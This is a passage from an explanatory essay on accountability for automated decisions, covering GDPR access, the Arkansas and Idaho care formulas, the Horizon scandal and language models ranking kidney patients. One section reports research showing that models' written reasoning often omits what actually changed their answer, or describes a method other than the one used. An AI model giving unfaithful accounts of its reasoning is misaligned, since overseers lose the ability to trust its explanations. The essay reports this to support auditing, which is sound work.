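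Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. Austrian law normally refused people access whenever it would expose a business secret, but the judges rejected that rule. A company that wants to protect a secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This procedure would suit an organ ranking well. Daniel can't check his place without the medical details of everyone above him, and he shouldn't have those. A judge or regulator could see the full list, have an expert rerun the ranking, and tell Daniel the result.

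The what-if explanation suits Daniel's case less well than CK's. CK had to reach a standard of creditworthiness, so the company could tell her what would have allowed her to meet it. Daniel has to rank above the other patients who match the donor, and those patients change with every liver. He would also have to show first that the ranking counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment in CK's case doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

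### Two formulas that cut home care

Public bodies often have an older duty to give reasons, whether or not they used a computer. English law has no general duty to do so, but judges require reasons where fairness demands them. Since the US Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, American officials have had to explain in advance why they want to end certain welfare benefits. Disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho relied on this principle when their states used formulas to cut their care.

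In Arkansas, nurses used to judge how many hours of paid help a disabled person needed at home. Starting in 2016, they asked each person 286 questions, and a program used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurses couldn't explain such cuts because they no longer decided the hours.

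A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's letters didn't give people adequate reasons. In a separate suit, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary block on the formula in 2017. A trial judge struck down the rule behind the formula in 2018 because the state hadn't properly told the public that it planned to replace the nurses' discretion.

The lawsuits also exposed mistakes in the software. The supplier had left out a rule about diabetes, and an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. The software followed written rules that anyone could have applied by hand to a few test cases, but apparently nobody at the agency had done that thoroughly enough to notice the mistakes.

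Idaho used a spreadsheet to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose it. Experts for the residents then found that gaps and errors had led the state to discard about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula. In 2016 the judge held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy the constitution, and that people had no fair way to challenge their budgets.

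The Idaho ruling is the more useful precedent because it dealt with the formula itself. Arkansas lost the state case over how it had adopted the rule, so it could lawfully have adopted a similar formula after proper consultation. In both states, residents learned what was wrong only because lawyers forced the state to disclose how its formula worked. One person appealing alone over a few hours of care would have had little chance.

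### When no one made a decision

Before a court reviews a decision, it may have to determine whether one was made. In 2014 an official at the Australian Taxation Office typed figures into a template, and a computer generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter offered to settle his tax debt for a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He borrowed money and paid. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

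Two of the three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The official had never decided to waive the interest, so the letter wasn't a decision and didn't bind anyone.

The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He warned that automated systems were already challenging the idea that a person must reach a conclusion before there is a decision, and thought the legal concept of a decision had to adapt. His view seems the better one for anyone who receives such a letter, because they can't see whether anyone at the agency had thought about it.

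On the majority's test, there may be no decision for a court to review, because nobody reached a conclusion about Daniel. He could try to challenge the adoption of the program instead, since people did decide on that. Legislators can also prevent the problem. Australia's social security law, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as a decision by the responsible official.

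### England's trust in computers

Even a complete record can be wrong. The Post Office in Britain introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, and it reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office prosecuted the people who ran the branches and secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

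Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, described this history in a February debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed the requirement in a 1999 Act on the advice of the Law Commission, and the change took effect the next year. Solicitors Journal notes that the Post Office had supported the repeal and was among those who benefited from it.

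Since then, judges have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Branch managers could rarely produce evidence of faults because it was in the files of the Post Office and of Fujitsu, which had built Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. A trustworthy record therefore also has to show every change and who made it.

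Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 but warned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. It suggested that the law might treat text messages differently from evidence that software generates itself. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny, one each for simple rule-based, partly automated and complex statistical systems. It also proposed that the prosecution bear the burden of proof.

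In February 2026, Chakrabarti withdrew an amendment that would have restored the old requirement. In March she proposed another that would have abolished the presumption and guaranteed a chance to challenge the evidence. Ministers preferred to change court procedure and leave the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament reproduces the March amendment and the debate, in which Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Another peer asked whether the rules for civil courts would change too. The answer would matter to Daniel, because a claim over a lost liver would be a civil one.

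On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was for the part of the rules on hearsay and was meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay part, and the presumption apparently still stood in early December.

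The committee has a point about everyday evidence, since a court shouldn't need an engineer to accept the time on a text message. The levels PROBabLE Futures proposed would address most of this concern. A body that relies on a score to refuse someone treatment is much better placed than the patient to prove the score was right, and a judge has little reason to give that body the benefit of the doubt if it hasn't kept the record.

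### Formulas, learned models and language models

Rerunning a decision explains more when the system is a readable formula like Idaho's, because an expert can repeat the sum in a spreadsheet and see which term lowered the budget. An investigator who has a saved learned model and the same inputs can reproduce the result, but explaining it means changing one input at a time and seeing how the output changes.

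Decisions made by a language model, which generates text in reply to text, are even harder to reproduce. The model's answer can depend on the exact wording of the request and on everything earlier in the conversation. Most models also generate words partly at random, so the same request can produce "Ruth" one day and "Daniel" the next. The company that runs the model may withdraw it within a year or two, and then nobody outside the company can rerun the request. An organisation that uses a language model has to save the full text of the exchange, including the answer, and the model's version and settings.

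A language model also differs from the other two by writing out reasons for its answer, which makes it look like the most accountable.

### Language models choose who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models choices that earlier researchers had put to people, each involving two patients and one kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and each model made the same 14 choices 60 times.

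The models usually matched the majority of people when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They matched it less often when the patients differed in their number of dependants, and one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the patient with fewer. People also disagreed with one another much more. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did.

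Another experiment tested how the models weigh one factor against another. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but some would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models picked the younger patient regardless of the other facts. In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and less to time spent waiting.

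The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 human choices. After training, the best predicted 77% of people's decisions, up from 58%. A decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same data, predicted 78%. For a choice with so few facts, a hospital that used the language model instead of the tree would give up a method anyone can read without gaining any accuracy.

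The models in that study are now at least a generation old. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 newer ones, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. People and models chose which of two patients should get a kidney, when one had damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models did so 9% of the time with extended reasoning and 25% of the time without it, and most models chose at random.

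This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which the models almost never flipped a coin. Rewording the random option made no difference. Hosseini and colleagues think the results differ because their two patients were medically identical, so only past behaviour separated them. The models rated the first patient about as responsible for that behaviour as people did. But they thought it much more unfair to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney, rating the unfairness 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

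The models' disagreement with most people on this question isn't necessarily a fault, because the models are closer than the public to two official policies. The UK's liver score ignores whether drinking caused the damage, and New York's ventilator guidelines call for a lottery when two adults can't be ranked on medical grounds.

The bigger worry is that a hospital could change its allocation policy by changing its supplier, without any committee voting on the new policy. In the later study, Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful behaviour, while GPT-5.4 mini gave it to the other patient in about a fifth of trials. Both studies used short invented cases, and neither tested a working transplant system.

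### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

Hosseini and colleagues also read the reasoning that some models wrote before choosing. In a large majority of the cases where a model had rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, it acknowledged that responsibility in its reasoning, then cited fairness as grounds for disregarding it. That could be how the model made its choice, but the text alone can't prove it.

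In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In a hospital, the hint might be a senior doctor's opinion in a referral letter. The model's written reasons could then discuss blood tests at length and omit the opinion that changed its answer.

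Another team at Anthropic looked inside a smaller model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another calculated the last digit. When the model was asked how it got 95, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had learned to write explanations by imitating people's, separately from learning to add, and nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its calculations.

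Also in 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a different symptom by asking models paired questions, such as whether one film came out before another and then the reverse. Some models answered "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern in 13% of pairs, but the best model tested did so in fewer than one in a thousand. Inconsistency this blatant may therefore be rare in good models, but the models in the Anthropic test, which measured something subtler, did badly.

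People, like models, can give reasons that they made up afterwards, but an official can be cross-examined, can lose their job and may have left emails behind. The best way to check a model's stated reason is to treat it as a prediction that changing the cited factor would change the decision. Suppose a model refuses a patient a bed and cites poor kidney function. An investigator reruns the case 100 times and gets 90 refusals, then changes the kidney result to normal and gets 88 refusals in another 100 runs. Kidney function evidently made little difference on its own.

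That test can make a genuine reason look false. If the system cited the patient's kidneys but the heart was also bad enough to justify refusal, changing the kidney data alone would not change the decision. Investigators also need to change factors in combination, which soon requires many runs. Hosseini and colleagues did some checking of this kind. The models still preferred a random choice when asked about the kidney without any questions on responsibility, which is better evidence than the explanations the models gave.

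### Who answers for it

The organisation that uses the system should usually be held to account first, because it chose the system, can switch it off and controls most of the record. For the faulty week in 2019, that organisation is NHSBT, which should answer for the missing test. It could also name one official to approve each version before release. That would help satisfy the tracing condition, as long as the official also understood the system.

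Designers should answer for faults that a buyer couldn't reasonably find. A new EU directive on product liability, which counts software as a product, will help people injured by such faults in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer ignores a court's order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This is close to the reverse of England's presumption. But the directive covers only defective products, so it may not apply when a public body uses a harsh formula exactly as designed.

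A reviewer can fairly be held responsible only for what they could see and change. Ruth's surgeon is responsible for accepting a damaged liver but not for Daniel's absence from the list.

Ministers answer to Parliament for the law, the budget and the bodies they oversee, but they can easily avoid doing so when a body operates at arm's length, as NHSBT and the Post Office do. In the March debate, Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the Horizon victims, complained about Capture, an older Post Office system. The government had agreed to pay compensation, yet the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. Beamish expected ministers to reply that the Post Office operates at arm's length.

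### What remains when the organ has gone

A court can restore a care budget or quash a conviction, but it can't take back a transplanted liver. The usual substitute is compensation, which English law makes hard to get. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had cut a man's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation by three votes to two, because he probably wouldn't have survived long-term even with a prompt diagnosis. Daniel could prove from a perfect record that a fault denied him an offer and still lose, if he couldn't show that the transplant would probably have gone ahead and spared him the harm.

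Daniel may get more from a correction that covers everyone. At the scheme's average rate, about 15 livers would have reached the adult lists during the eight faulty days. Staff could rerun the allocation of each one and write to any patient who should have had an offer. American hospitals restored lost waiting time to Black kidney patients in this way, but waiting time gives no extra priority on the UK's main liver list. So NHSBT would have to raise Daniel's rank for the next suitable liver, putting him ahead of someone who had done nothing wrong. That is probably still fair if the error was clear and he remains well enough for the operation.

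If Daniel has died, an inquest might establish what happened, which would at least give his family an explanation. If the danger continues, coroners in England and Wales can report it to the organisation responsible, which must reply within 56 days. Its reply can lead to a better system for other patients.

### Looking in from outside

If the records exist, auditors can rerun a sample of decisions, including ones nobody complained about. In Pennsylvania, new answers had overwritten old ones, so the auditors could often report only that they could not tell who had made the decision.

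Published impact assessments describe whole systems, so even an honest one can't explain why a particular person's application stalled. Canada's government publishes one for a system that sorts visitor-visa applications by risk to decide how staff handle them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares that assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasize safeguards and limited effects. Applicants pieced together how decisions worked from one another's experiences, and they described long waits as a harm in themselves, which the assessment hardly captures. People who post on Reddit aren't typical of all applicants.

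Outsiders can learn a surprising amount about a system by testing it, without seeing its code. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the inscrutability of algorithms is a myth, because a patient mostly wants to know how the system behaves in one case, and a public calculator can show that. Independent scrutiny can also change who is in charge. Attia, Rowe and Harrison argued for transparency in their 2023 *Lancet* paper, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and Rowe is now one of the two people leading the changes to the scheme.

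A calculator only applies the formula its author put into it, though. On 14 September 2019, Daniel could have typed in his results and got a correct score. The fault affected which patients appeared on the list, so he would have needed NHSBT's own record of that night to find out that his name was missing.
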